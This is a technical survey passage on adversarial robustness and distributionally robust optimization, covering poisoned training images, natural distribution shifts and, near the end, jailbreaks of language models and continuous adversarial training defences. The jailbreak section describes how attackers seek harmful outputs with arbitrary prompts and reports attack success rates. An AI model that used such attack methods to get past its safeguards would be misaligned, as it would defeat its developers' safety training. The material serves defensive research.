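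On its own, this divergence fails for continuous data. P then gives every single training example probability zero, so KL(Pₙ, P) is infinite. Bennouna and colleagues get around this with an intermediate distribution P̃. Their uncertainty set contains every Q for which some P̃ satisfies both

- P̃ comes from Pₙ by changes within a set N, except for a share α of the mass, which may change in any way; and
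- KL(P̃, Q) ≤ r.

N covers small noise and test-time attacks, α covers training examples that somebody has replaced entirely, and r covers sampling error. When α and r are both zero, only the pointwise attacker's set remains. If the attacks stay within N and less than a fraction α of the training examples are corrupted, then the worst loss over the full set is at least the loss on attacked test data, with probability 1 − e^(−rn + O(1)).

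A short argument shows why such sets work when α is zero. We divide the inputs of each class into cells no wider than σ, with m cells in total, and define P̃ to give each cell the same probability as the sample does and to have the same conditional distribution as P within each cell. Pₙ can then be turned into P̃ by moving probability only within cells, a distance of at most σ. The divergence KL(P̃, P) depends only on the cells' probabilities, and a standard counting argument shows that it exceeds r with probability at most (n + 1)^m·e^(−rn).

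If an attacker moves every input by at most ε, the attack turns P̃ into a distribution within ε + σ of Pₙ. Applying the attack to both P̃ and P cannot increase the divergence between them. The attacked population therefore lies in the set with noise radius ε + σ and sampling allowance r. The cells do not depend on the model, so the guarantee holds for all models at once, however many parameters they have.

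Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the limit on each change by a Wasserstein ball of finite order, so that only the average change counts. Their guarantee has the same form and fails with probability at most

e^(−rn)·(4/δ)^m,

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs, and δ depends on the extra radius σ. For this to mean anything, r must exceed m·log(4/δ)/n.

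Liu and colleagues argue that m is manageable because images vary in far fewer directions (about 26 for CIFAR-10) than they have pixels. But even 26 directions make m too large. If two balls per direction were enough, m would be 2²⁶, about 67 million, and with 50,000 images r would have to exceed 1,800, whereas their experiments use r = 0.1.

In training, both methods attack a batch of examples and then find the weights pᵢ that maximize the weighted average loss while keeping the divergence from equal weights within r. The solution is pᵢ ∝ 1/(η − Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is the attacked loss of example i and η is a number above the largest loss. For two examples with losses 1 and 3 and r = 0.1, the weights are 0.29 and 0.71, which raises the average loss from 2 to 2.43.

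The algorithm only reweights attacked training examples, which is an easier problem than the one in the theorem. With r = 0.1, the theorem's full set also allows distributions that put up to 9.5% of their mass on inputs unlike anything in the sample. The loss the algorithm computes can therefore be lower than the worst loss in the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and 10-step attacks of radius 8/255.

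| Training method | Unaltered images | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| Soft limit (Bui and colleagues) | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| Bennouna and colleagues | 83.95% | 51.23% | 47.32% |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.34% | 51.95% | 48.58% |

The soft limit alone hardly reduces overfitting. Adding a sampling allowance, as Liu and colleagues do, halves the drop from best to final accuracy. The final network is also 2.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack than one trained with ordinary adversarial training. A larger allowance of r = 0.2 reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 80.4%.

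However, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping still beats both new methods when each is stopped at its best point. The same holds for a larger network, where the best scores are 55.64% for ordinary adversarial training and 53.87% for Liu and colleagues' method. The sampling allowance mainly reduces the harm from training too long.

Bennouna and colleagues report that their own method outperformed earlier defences in every setting they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including combinations of corrupted training data and test-time attacks, and that its training loss was an upper bound on the adversarial test loss. They tuned N, α and r on validation data. On CIFAR-100, however, Liu and colleagues found that the method ended at 21.15%, slightly below the 21.87% of ordinary adversarial training.

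### Guarantees for large samples

Counting cells of the input space is hopeless for images, but one can measure the richness of the family of models instead. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, do this for losses between 0 and B. Let V(P) be the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the family can reach when the ball surrounds P. They prove that

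probability( V(P) − V(Pₙ) ≥ 2Dₙ + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²/B²),

and the same with P and Pₙ exchanged. Dₙ measures the richness of the family and shrinks like 1/√n for typical families with a fixed number of parameters. They also show that a model trained on the sample is close to the best for the population: its worst-case loss is at most 4Dₙ + t above the minimum, except with probability exp(−nt²/(2B²)), plus whatever error the training algorithm leaves.

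The theorem compares one robust problem with another, so the ball around the sample does not have to contain P here. The bounds do not depend on the radius, so they are suited to an attacker whose radius stays fixed as the sample grows. They cover the hard pointwise limit, many soft limits, and, for classification, sets formed by reweighting the examples and then moving them. The theorem requires independent examples, a loss with bounded slope in the input, and a model family that a finite number of models can approximate to any given precision.

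The bound is too loose to be useful for modern networks because Dₙ typically grows with the number of parameters, in the same way as the sampling term in the certificate of Sinha and colleagues.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, allow every possible classifier and study how much the lowest adversarial risk Rₙ varies from sample to sample. Their attacker pays a penalty for moving inputs, such as (distance/ε)^p with p > 1. As the sample grows,

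√n·(Rₙ − E[Rₙ]) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var[ g(X, Y) ].

The optimal potential g describes how the lowest risk changes when the population gains a little mass at an input with a given label. The limit requires g to be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes with densities and connected supports, provided the attack leaves part of at least one class unpaired with the other.

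The result is centred on E[Rₙ], not the population value, so it does not give a confidence interval for the population. The sample value can be much too low on average, as with the lower bounds computed on real images. A second theorem is centred on the population value, but only after both the sample and the population have been blurred with the same random noise. It also needs conditions on the tails of the data and the smoothness of the noise.

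Kim and Kwon exclude the hard pointwise limit because it can make the lowest risk jump after a small shift in the data. In the toy data at radius 0.5, shifting the point 0.4 to 0.401 cuts the lowest error from 25% to zero, because perturbations can no longer bring that point and −0.6 together. In Kim and Kwon's three-class example, an arbitrarily small shift halves the lowest risk from 2/3 to 1/3. Birrell and Shen can include the hard limit because their losses have bounded slope, so a small shift in the data changes each model's worst loss only slightly.

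For the penalized attacker, Kim and Kwon also bound how far the best classifier for the sample is from the best for the population. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) when the input dimension d is above 2. If the data are bounded, a similar rate holds with their intrinsic dimension in place of d. Because the bound allows every classifier, it does not depend on a parameter count, but the sample must again cover the input space.

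### Altered training data

So far the training examples have been genuine draws from P. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who changes every training input by at most ε, keeps the correct labels, and wants the trained model to fail on unaltered inputs. A company that collects images from public websites could face such an attacker.

The W∞ distance is symmetric, so if the altered distribution P̂ lies within ε of the clean distribution P, then P lies within ε of P̂. A defender can therefore center a W∞ ball of radius ε on P̂ and know that it contains P.

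By the W∞ identity, the adversarial risk on the altered data is the worst risk in that ball, so the clean risk cannot exceed it. Adversarial training on altered data therefore minimizes an upper bound on the clean risk.

On the toy data, an attacker with ε = 0.4 can shift all four points left to −2.4, −1.0, 0 and 2.6. Any boundary from −1.0 up to just below 0 then separates the classes. Ordinary training could put the boundary at −0.8, which leaves the original point at −0.6 on the wrong side. Adversarial training with radius 0.4 on the shifted data has to put the boundary between −0.6 and −0.4, and every boundary there classifies the original data correctly.

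If the perturbation sets are not symmetric, then for each altered input the defender has to train on every input the attacker could have made it from. If there will also be a test-time attacker with radius ε₂, the defender should train with radius ε + ε₂, by the triangle inequality.

Tao and colleagues explain the effect with two Gaussian classes that have one strong coordinate, with means ±1, and d weak ones, with means ±η. The attacker can shift each coordinate by 2η. One option is to reverse the weak coordinates, so that they point to the wrong class. The other is to exaggerate them to three times their size, so that the learner relies on them too much. With η = 0.01, d = 10,000 and noise of standard deviation 1, the best classifiers for each kind of training data have these accuracies on clean data:

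| Weak coordinates in training | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Exaggerated | 89.7% | 92.1% |

The robust classifier ignores the weak coordinates when the attacker has reversed them. It gives them almost exactly the right weight when the attacker has exaggerated them, because the simulated attack removes what the attacker added.

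### Experiments with altered images

Tao and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8/255 in six ways and trained a ResNet-18 on each version. The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Each image towards another class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
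| Each image towards its own class | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| One pattern per class, towards another class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| One pattern per class, towards its own class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |
| Changes made by a trained network | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |

The random patterns reduce test accuracy to the level of guessing. They took 0.1 minutes to produce, while the attack in the last row took more than five days. Each pattern predicts its class perfectly, so the network apparently learns the patterns instead of the objects, and the test images have no patterns. With adversarial training, accuracy stays within about 2.5 points of its level on clean data in all six cases.

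The best training radius for the defence depends on the attack. In a separate test, the attacker changed images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, which is also the radius the theorem requires. The best radius was about 0.4 against the patterns that Tao and colleagues computed from a trained network, 0.25 against separate changes to each image, and 0.1 against random patterns. Training with too small a radius left much of the damage, and too large a radius slightly reduced accuracy.

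The shape of the perturbation set can matter more than its size. Tao and colleagues used images that stack an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. Networks learned only the digits, which are easier, so accuracy fell to about 49% when the digits were randomized at test time. Adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 to the whole image did not help. Training against attacks that could change the digit completely but not the photograph raised accuracy with random digits to about 90%.

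### Where this defence stops

Adversarial training protects against altered training data, but it lowers accuracy by 9.4 points on clean CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues suggest adding clean examples where they are available, which helped both kinds of training in their tests on house numbers.

Their attacks were also aimed at ordinary training. An attacker who expects adversarial training can try to make the bound useless by moving the classes closer together. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means −2 and 2, an attacker with ε = 1 shifts the means to −1 and 1, and the simulated attack in training then moves each by another 1, so that they coincide. Every boundary now has an adversarial risk of 50%, so minimising that risk does not favour the correct boundary at 0 over one at 3, which misclassifies 42% of the clean data. The bound still holds, but it only guarantees an error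 of at most 50%. In general, the classes need to be about 4ε apart for the defence to be safe against such an attacker, twice as far as for a test-time attack of the same radius.

For a finite training set, the bound covers the original versions of the training examples but not new inputs from the population, so sampling error remains and the model can still overfit.

Finally, every change has to be small and every label correct. In this version of W∞, a single flipped label puts the altered data infinitely far from the original. Bennouna and colleagues cite an earlier result in which altering 1% of the labels on training emails defeated a spam filter. The share α in their set covers such attacks.

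## Changes that lie outside the perturbation set

No theorem about the W∞ ball guarantees that a network that ignores small changes will also cope with a new camera, bad weather or a drawing of a horse, because these changes put the data far outside the ball. Many researchers have hoped that it will, since such a network might have learned what a horse really looks like.

Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range changes each colour value by about 25/255, three times the usual limit, and moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the usual limit of 0.5. Two photographs of the same horse are usually even further apart, because the horse's edges fall on different pixels. In the toy data, a boundary at −0.1 withstands any change smaller than 0.5, but adding 1 to every input moves inputs at −0.6 to 0.4 and makes a quarter of the answers wrong.

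At a new hospital, a different scanner may change the contrast of every image, and the patients may differ too. If the disease is more common there, the W∞ distance between the old and new distributions with fixed labels is infinite, even if the scans of sick patients look the same as before. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites detectors of pneumonia and COVID-19 that relied on marks specific to one hospital and did poorly at others.

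### Attacks of another type

Even two kinds of small change can require different classifiers. In the earlier Gaussian example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, the best classifier against an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 ignores the weak coordinates. Against an ℓ2 limit of 1, that classifier has an error of 23%, while one that uses all the coordinates has 16%. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved in 2019 that such conflicts are unavoidable for some data. In their experiments, networks trained against several attacks at once were less robust to each attack than networks trained against that attack alone.

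The protection can be narrow, as it is on MNIST. Lukas Schott and co-authors reported in 2018 that the network of Mądry and colleagues was highly vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks and to attacks that change only a few pixels. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it did little better than an ordinary network whose input pixels were rounded to black or white. Rounding undoes a change of 0.3 to a black or white pixel, but not a change of 0.6, which an ℓ2 attacker can make to a few pixels.

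Rotations and shifts differ more from the training attack. Logan Engstrom and co-authors found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019) that robustness to them is largely unrelated to ℓ∞ robustness, and that combining both kinds of attack lowers accuracy more than either alone. In 2019, Daniel Kang and co-authors introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks on attacks they were not trained against, such as snow or fog placed to cause mistakes. The defences available at the time gave little protection against these attacks.

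### Noise, blur and fog

No attacker chooses corruptions such as noise and fog, so a network only has to handle a typical change, not the worst one. Dong Yin and co-authors found in 2019 that adversarial training improves accuracy under corruptions that mostly affect fine detail, such as random noise, but lowers it under those that change large areas smoothly, such as fog and reduced contrast. Averaging accuracy over many corruptions can hide both effects.

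Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet photograph collection. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was roughly the same for all of them. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* were also 88% to 89% as accurate on corrupted images as on clean ones, with or without adversarial training at a fixed ℓ2 limit. On average, then, the robust networks do worse on corrupted images mainly because they do worse on images in general.

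### New photographs of familiar objects

Comparing raw accuracies on a new test set is misleading for the same reason. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% on new photographs and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate, but it loses far more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

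ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ its accuracy on the new one, and β(acc₁) the accuracy on the new set that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ typically reach. They estimated β by fitting a straight line after converting accuracies to log-odds. They also measured relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a defence causes in a given network, because a defence could raise ρ simply by making the network worse everywhere.

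"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on both test sets, but every network was less accurate on ImageNetV2. When accuracy on ImageNetV2 was plotted against accuracy on the original set, the 78 ordinary networks lay almost exactly on the fitted line.

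Robustness to artificial changes hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with correlations of 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for ℓp attacks. Training on much more data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. The best network on ImageNetV2 was trained on 300 million extra images and reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another network trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness.

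There were two exceptions in favour of adversarial training. For video, each network's score was its accuracy on the worst frame among the neighbours of a given frame, which look almost the same to a person. Adversarially trained networks had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But their accuracy on the worst frames was 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than that of comparable ordinary networks, because the smaller drop didn't make up for their lower initial accuracy. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained network gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of actual accuracy.

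*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) later compared 55 ImageNet models, including Transformers, using curves of accuracy against attack strength. It reports a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness within the same architecture. This trade-off is a worse result for adversarial training than a correlation near zero, though a comparison across many architectures could easily hide a trade-off within each. Pre-training on more data, or on unlabelled data, significantly improved natural robustness.

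*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that a model's advantage under one degree of shift can disappear under a slightly stronger shift of the same type, including for large pre-trained models.

### Reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training can also make some natural shifts more harmful. A spurious feature is one that goes along with the label in the training data without determining it, as water does in photographs of ducks. Moayeri and colleagues studied such features in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y by θ·x. An attacker with radius ε raises the squared error at one input to

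(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖_*)²,

where ‖θ‖_* is again the fastest rate at which the prediction can change. For Gaussian data the average is

σ² + 1.6·ε·‖θ‖_*·σ + ε²·‖θ‖_*²,

with σ the standard deviation of the prediction error without an attacker. Adversarial training therefore favours a small ‖θ‖_*, and spurious features can help to make it small.

Suppose y equals a core feature x₁, and a spurious feature x₂ always equals x₁ in training. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) then predict equally well. Under an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_* is the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.71 for (½, ½), so spreading the weight reduces the harm from the attack. Under an ℓ∞ attack, ‖θ‖_* is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 for both. But if x₂ is recorded on a scale three times as large, the weights (0, ⅓) predict just as well and reduce that sum to ⅓. If x₂ later becomes independent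 of x₁, only the weights (1, 0) still predict perfectly.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, covering two architectures, two norms and five radii per norm. They pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy fell when the backgrounds came from random classes instead of the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten networks trained with an ℓ2 limit and five of the ten trained with an ℓ∞ limit. For a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 radius of 5, accuracy fell by 18.9% of its value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

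Waterbirds gave similar results. In this data set, 95% of the training images show land birds on land or water birds on water, and the rest have the backgrounds swapped. All the ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap between the two groups than ordinary networks.

Their evidence from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, is weaker. Adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio of ObjectNet to ImageNet accuracy, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to spurious features. But the lines Taori and colleagues fitted suggest that less accurate networks lose a larger share of their accuracy in any case. If a shift lowers every network's log-odds of a correct answer by 1.7, a network with 76% accuracy falls to 37% and one with 60% falls to 22%. The ratio is then 0.48 for the first network and 0.36 for the second, even if both use backgrounds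 in the same way.

### When the minority gains

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) argue that the harm depends on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easy each feature is to learn. In their model, the label y is ±1 with equal probability. A core feature is normally distributed around y·μ₁, and a spurious feature around a·μ₂, where a is ±1 and equals y with probability ζ. The minority group consists of the examples where a and y differ. The features' separabilities are μ₁² and μ₂² when the noise has variance 1.

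Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so they replace it with two stages. They first find the best linear classifier for the clean data, then shift every training example against that classifier and find the best classifier for the shifted data. An ℓ∞ attack shifts both features by ε. An ℓ2 attack shifts each feature in proportion to its weight, and they multiply the ℓ2 radius by the square root of the number of dimensions to make the two attacks comparable.

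Solving this model for ε = 0.1 and noise of variance 1 gives the following accuracies for the minority group on clean test data.

| ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Clean training | ℓ∞ shift | ℓ2 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 75.6% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 57.7% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 1 | 82.3% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| 95% | 1 | 1.5 | 38.6% | 34.1% | 33.9% |

The minority gains from the ℓ∞ shift if the correlation is moderate or the core feature is easier to learn. A rough explanation is that the shift reduces both features by the same amount, so the one with the weaker average signal loses a larger share. With ζ = 75%, the spurious feature's average in the direction of the label is 0.5, so a shift of 0.1 removes a fifth of it, but a tenth of the core feature's average. The ℓ2 attack shifts the feature with the larger weight more. That is the core feature in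 all four rows, so the attack pushes the second classifier towards the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues mapped the same pattern for ε = 0.01 and means between 0.5 and 3. Their experiments with linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data agreed with the theory for both the two-stage method and ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues ran no tests on photographs, where separability is hard to measure or control.

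One earlier experiment on photographs suggests that mild ℓ∞ training can help. *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples* (Chiu and Ma, 2022) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained with a radius of 2/255. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 73.5% to 75.2% on Waterbirds and from 70.5% to 73% on CelebA, a collection of portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender. These gains are small. The smallest CelebA test group has 180 images, so if it was also the worst group, the 2.5-point gain amounts to four or five portraits.

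Group DRO, which uses a different uncertainty set, helped much more. It minimizes the loss on the worst mixture of known groups, so it guards directly against a change in their proportions. Without adversarial training, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.2% on Waterbirds and 86.6% on CelebA. Adding attacks weighted by group raised the Waterbirds figure to 89.1% but gave no clear benefit on CelebA. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example.

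### A distance that fits the shift

If pixel distance describes a shift poorly, a defender can choose another transport cost. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, measure the distance between two images by the size of the transformation that turns one into the other. If no such transformation exists, or the labels differ, the distance is infinite. One of their transformations multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. Doubling the red and halving the green has size √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, even though it may greatly change thousands of pixel values.

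The defence applies a random transformation of the same kind to every input before classifying it. Two images that differ by a small transformation then produce almost the same distribution of randomized images, so the classifier has almost the same chance of being right on both. Let ψ(d) bound the total variation distance between those two distributions when the images are d apart, and let ψ be increasing and concave. For a shifted distribution Q within W₁ distance ε of P, take a coupling π whose average distance is at most ε. Then

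|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ E_π[ ψ(d(x, x′)) ] ≤ ψ( E_π[ d(x, x′) ] ) ≤ ψ(ε).

The middle step uses Jensen's inequality, which applies because ψ is concave. The bound holds for any classifier, even if the size of the shift varies from image to image.

For colour shifts with Gaussian randomization of standard deviation σ,

ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2·σ) ).

With σ = 10 and an average shift of size 1, this bound is 0.04. A randomized classifier with 85% accuracy on the original distribution therefore keeps at least 81% accuracy under any such shift, natural or adversarial. An average shift of size 5 would lower the guarantee to 65%. For changes in brightness and saturation, randomizing uniformly over a range of width a gives ψ(ε) = ε/a, so when a = 12, an average shift of 1.2 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points.

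The randomization can sometimes remove the effect of the shift completely. Rotating all hues by a random angle produces the same distribution whatever the original rotation was, so ψ is zero. Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way for hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, they kept one randomly chosen colour channel and certified 87.1%. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence because the accuracy on the original distribution is an estimate. They took about 25 seconds to compute. But the randomization also removes information that might have helped the network, such as the true colour of a frog.

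A defender has to choose the transformation in advance. The transformation must leave labels unchanged, and applying it with two parameters in succession must equal applying it once with their sum. The guarantee for hue does not cover fog. No change of hue turns one photograph of a horse into another, so a newly photographed test set is infinitely far from the old one under this distance. The defender also needs to know the average size of the shift to use the bounds that grow with ε. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distances may not suit more complicated changes, such as weather patterns or facial expressions.

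### Whether attackers need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the usual perturbation set also poorly describes real attackers. They found no convincing security scenario in which an attacker has to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly. A spammer can write a new message, and somebody who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

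An attacker who can choose the input may not need to perturb anything. The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered test images, so an attacker who tries eleven random test images has a 51% chance of finding at least one it misclassifies. Gilmer and colleagues point out that robustness to small changes does not protect against an attacker who keeps trying inputs.

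One reply is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. Any attacker who can make large changes to pixel values can also make small ones, so a network that fails under small changes is not safe from the stronger attacker either. Such an attacker may still have easier ways to succeed, however. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors gave other reasons for worst-case tests in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019): these tests reveal failures that random tests miss, and they measure how far machines are from human perception. Taori and colleagues did not want their results to discourage work on adversarial examples, which they call a genuine security problem however they relate to natural shifts.

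The known attacks on deployed classifiers mostly support Gilmer and colleagues' description of attackers. Kan Yuan and co-authors studied sexual advertisements on social media in which the advertisers had tried to get past image filters with visible changes such as noise, rotation and partial covering. These changes are much like the stickers on a stop sign that Anderson and colleagues describe as inconspicuous but not imperceptible. In their 2022 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Giovanni Apruzzese and co-authors examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found simple tricks such as blurred or cropped logos.

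In 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber got most of the malware it tried past Cylance's antivirus product, which relied on machine learning, by appending text from a video game to each file. The malware still worked because it never read the added text. A perturbation set that limits how much of a file may change would describe this attacker poorly, since adding a lot of harmless text is easy.

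## Harmful requests to language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway is called a jailbreak. Someone who wants harmful instructions from the model can discard the original request and write a completely different one.

A robust image classifier must give the same answer when its input changes slightly. For language models, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes the aim as output safety, meaning that the model should not produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. The attacker's prompt does not have to keep the meaning of an earlier request, because safety depends only on the model's output.

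### A perturbation set of nearly all prompts

Researchers have no agreed distance between prompts. Counting changed words works badly, because adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while translating it changes every word but keeps the meaning. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) requires researchers to specify the input space and the admissible attacks before they measure anything. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than robustness to small perturbations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that certificates like those for image classifiers cover constrained changes to an input. Such a constraint is hard to state when the attacker may use nearly any prompt.

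Suppose the attacker may use any prompt in Z, the set of all token sequences up to some maximum length. If y is the harmful response the attacker wants, the adversarial risk is

E[ max over x′ in Z of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The maximum does not depend on the original prompt x. The uncertainty set contains every distribution over prompts, so it has no meaningful centre or radius, and one bad prompt for each y is enough to make the risk as large as possible. As with synonym lists, checking every prompt to find the worst one is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens.

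A model that refuses every request would have very low risk but be useless. The training objective therefore needs another term that rewards good answers to ordinary requests, and any evaluation of robustness needs to measure helpfulness too.

### Perturbing the numbers behind the words

A language model first converts each token v into a list of numbers, its embedding E(v). Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturb these numbers during training instead of searching for new words. For a prompt x with n tokens, the perturbation set contains all sequences

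E(x₁) + δ₁, …, E(xₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

Embeddings can change continuously, so gradient attacks work on them much as they do on images. An earlier method that searched for real text during training needed 299 times as much computation.

Write x + δ for the perturbed sequence, y for a harmful response and r for a refusal. Continuous adversarial training, as this method is called, lowers the loss

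L = log p_θ(y | x + δ) − log p_θ(r | x + δ),

which makes the harmful response less likely and the refusal more likely. The attack chooses δ to make y more likely. It ignores the refusal term, so it does not maximize exactly the loss that training minimizes.

Suppose the distance between two prompts of equal length is the largest distance between corresponding embeddings, and prompts of different lengths are infinitely far apart. The attacker's distributions then form a W∞ ball around the training prompts, with the harmful response in place of the label. Xhonneux and colleagues used radii of 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. Two perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times the radius. Unless some tokens have almost identical embeddings, the original prompt is therefore the only real prompt in its ball. A ball of any finite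 radius also excludes prompts with a different number of tokens, and so excludes added text and most translations.

The method can therefore protect against real prompts only if robustness carries over to inputs outside the ball, which it does to some extent. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), continuous training reduced the average success rate of four attack types on Mistral-7B from 85% to 10%, although the test set had only 40 harmful requests.

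Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified model. A linear transformer sees N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker changes M of the examples by at most ρ each. After training with embedding radius ε, the error under attack is at most

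a · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + b,

where a and b are constants and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, the first term falls as ε grows.

However, the inputs in this model are lists of real numbers rather than tokens. Changing an input by a distance ρ moves its embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, so an embedding ball of that radius contains the embeddings of the attacked inputs. Real text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, and the theorem does not explain why training on a ball that contains almost no other text should help against new text.

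Continuous training can make a model much less helpful. Fu and Wang measured how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older reference model. The training reduced this share from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B and from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B. Their method adds a penalty that makes the singular values more equal, and it raised the share for Mistral-7B to 29%. But they also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which may explain much of the improvement, since changing the weight of the new penalty made little difference.

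### Reweighting the training prompts

Zhang and colleagues add an explicit uncertainty set, a Kullback-Leibler ball around the training distribution. Their method, WARDEN, attacks each prompt's embeddings as before and then gives prompt i a weight proportional to

exp( Lᵢ / (λ + κ) ),

where Lᵢ is its loss under attack. The size of the ball determines λ, and κ is a fixed penalty that keeps the calculation stable. If λ + κ is 2, a prompt with a loss of 3 gets about 2.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 1.

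Adding WARDEN to one form of continuous training reduced the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44% to 21%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. On Zephyr-7B, the same addition reduced the rate from 23% to 12%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless test questions, down from 97.5%.

As with the altered panda, a new prompt is infinitely far from the training data under this divergence. WARDEN can give rare training prompts more weight, but it cannot add a kind of prompt that the training set lacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that WARDEN guarantees nothing against substantially different attacks.

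### Coverage of the prompt distribution

Hu and colleagues try to add the missing prompts. They observe that models trained with continuous attacks still fail on simple rewordings and translations, and they distinguish two sources of error. The first is in approximating the prompt distribution, because a small training set poorly represents the prompts people might write, and robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning. The second is in finding the worst perturbation of a given prompt. In their view, earlier methods addressed the second error but neglected the first.

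They start from q(x, y), the distribution of prompts and responses in natural language, and keep only the pairs with a harmful response. Sampling from this restricted distribution amounts to drawing a harmful response y, then a prompt x from q(x | y). The restricted distribution gives the problem a centre again, and it puts the most weight on prompts that naturally go with a harmful response.

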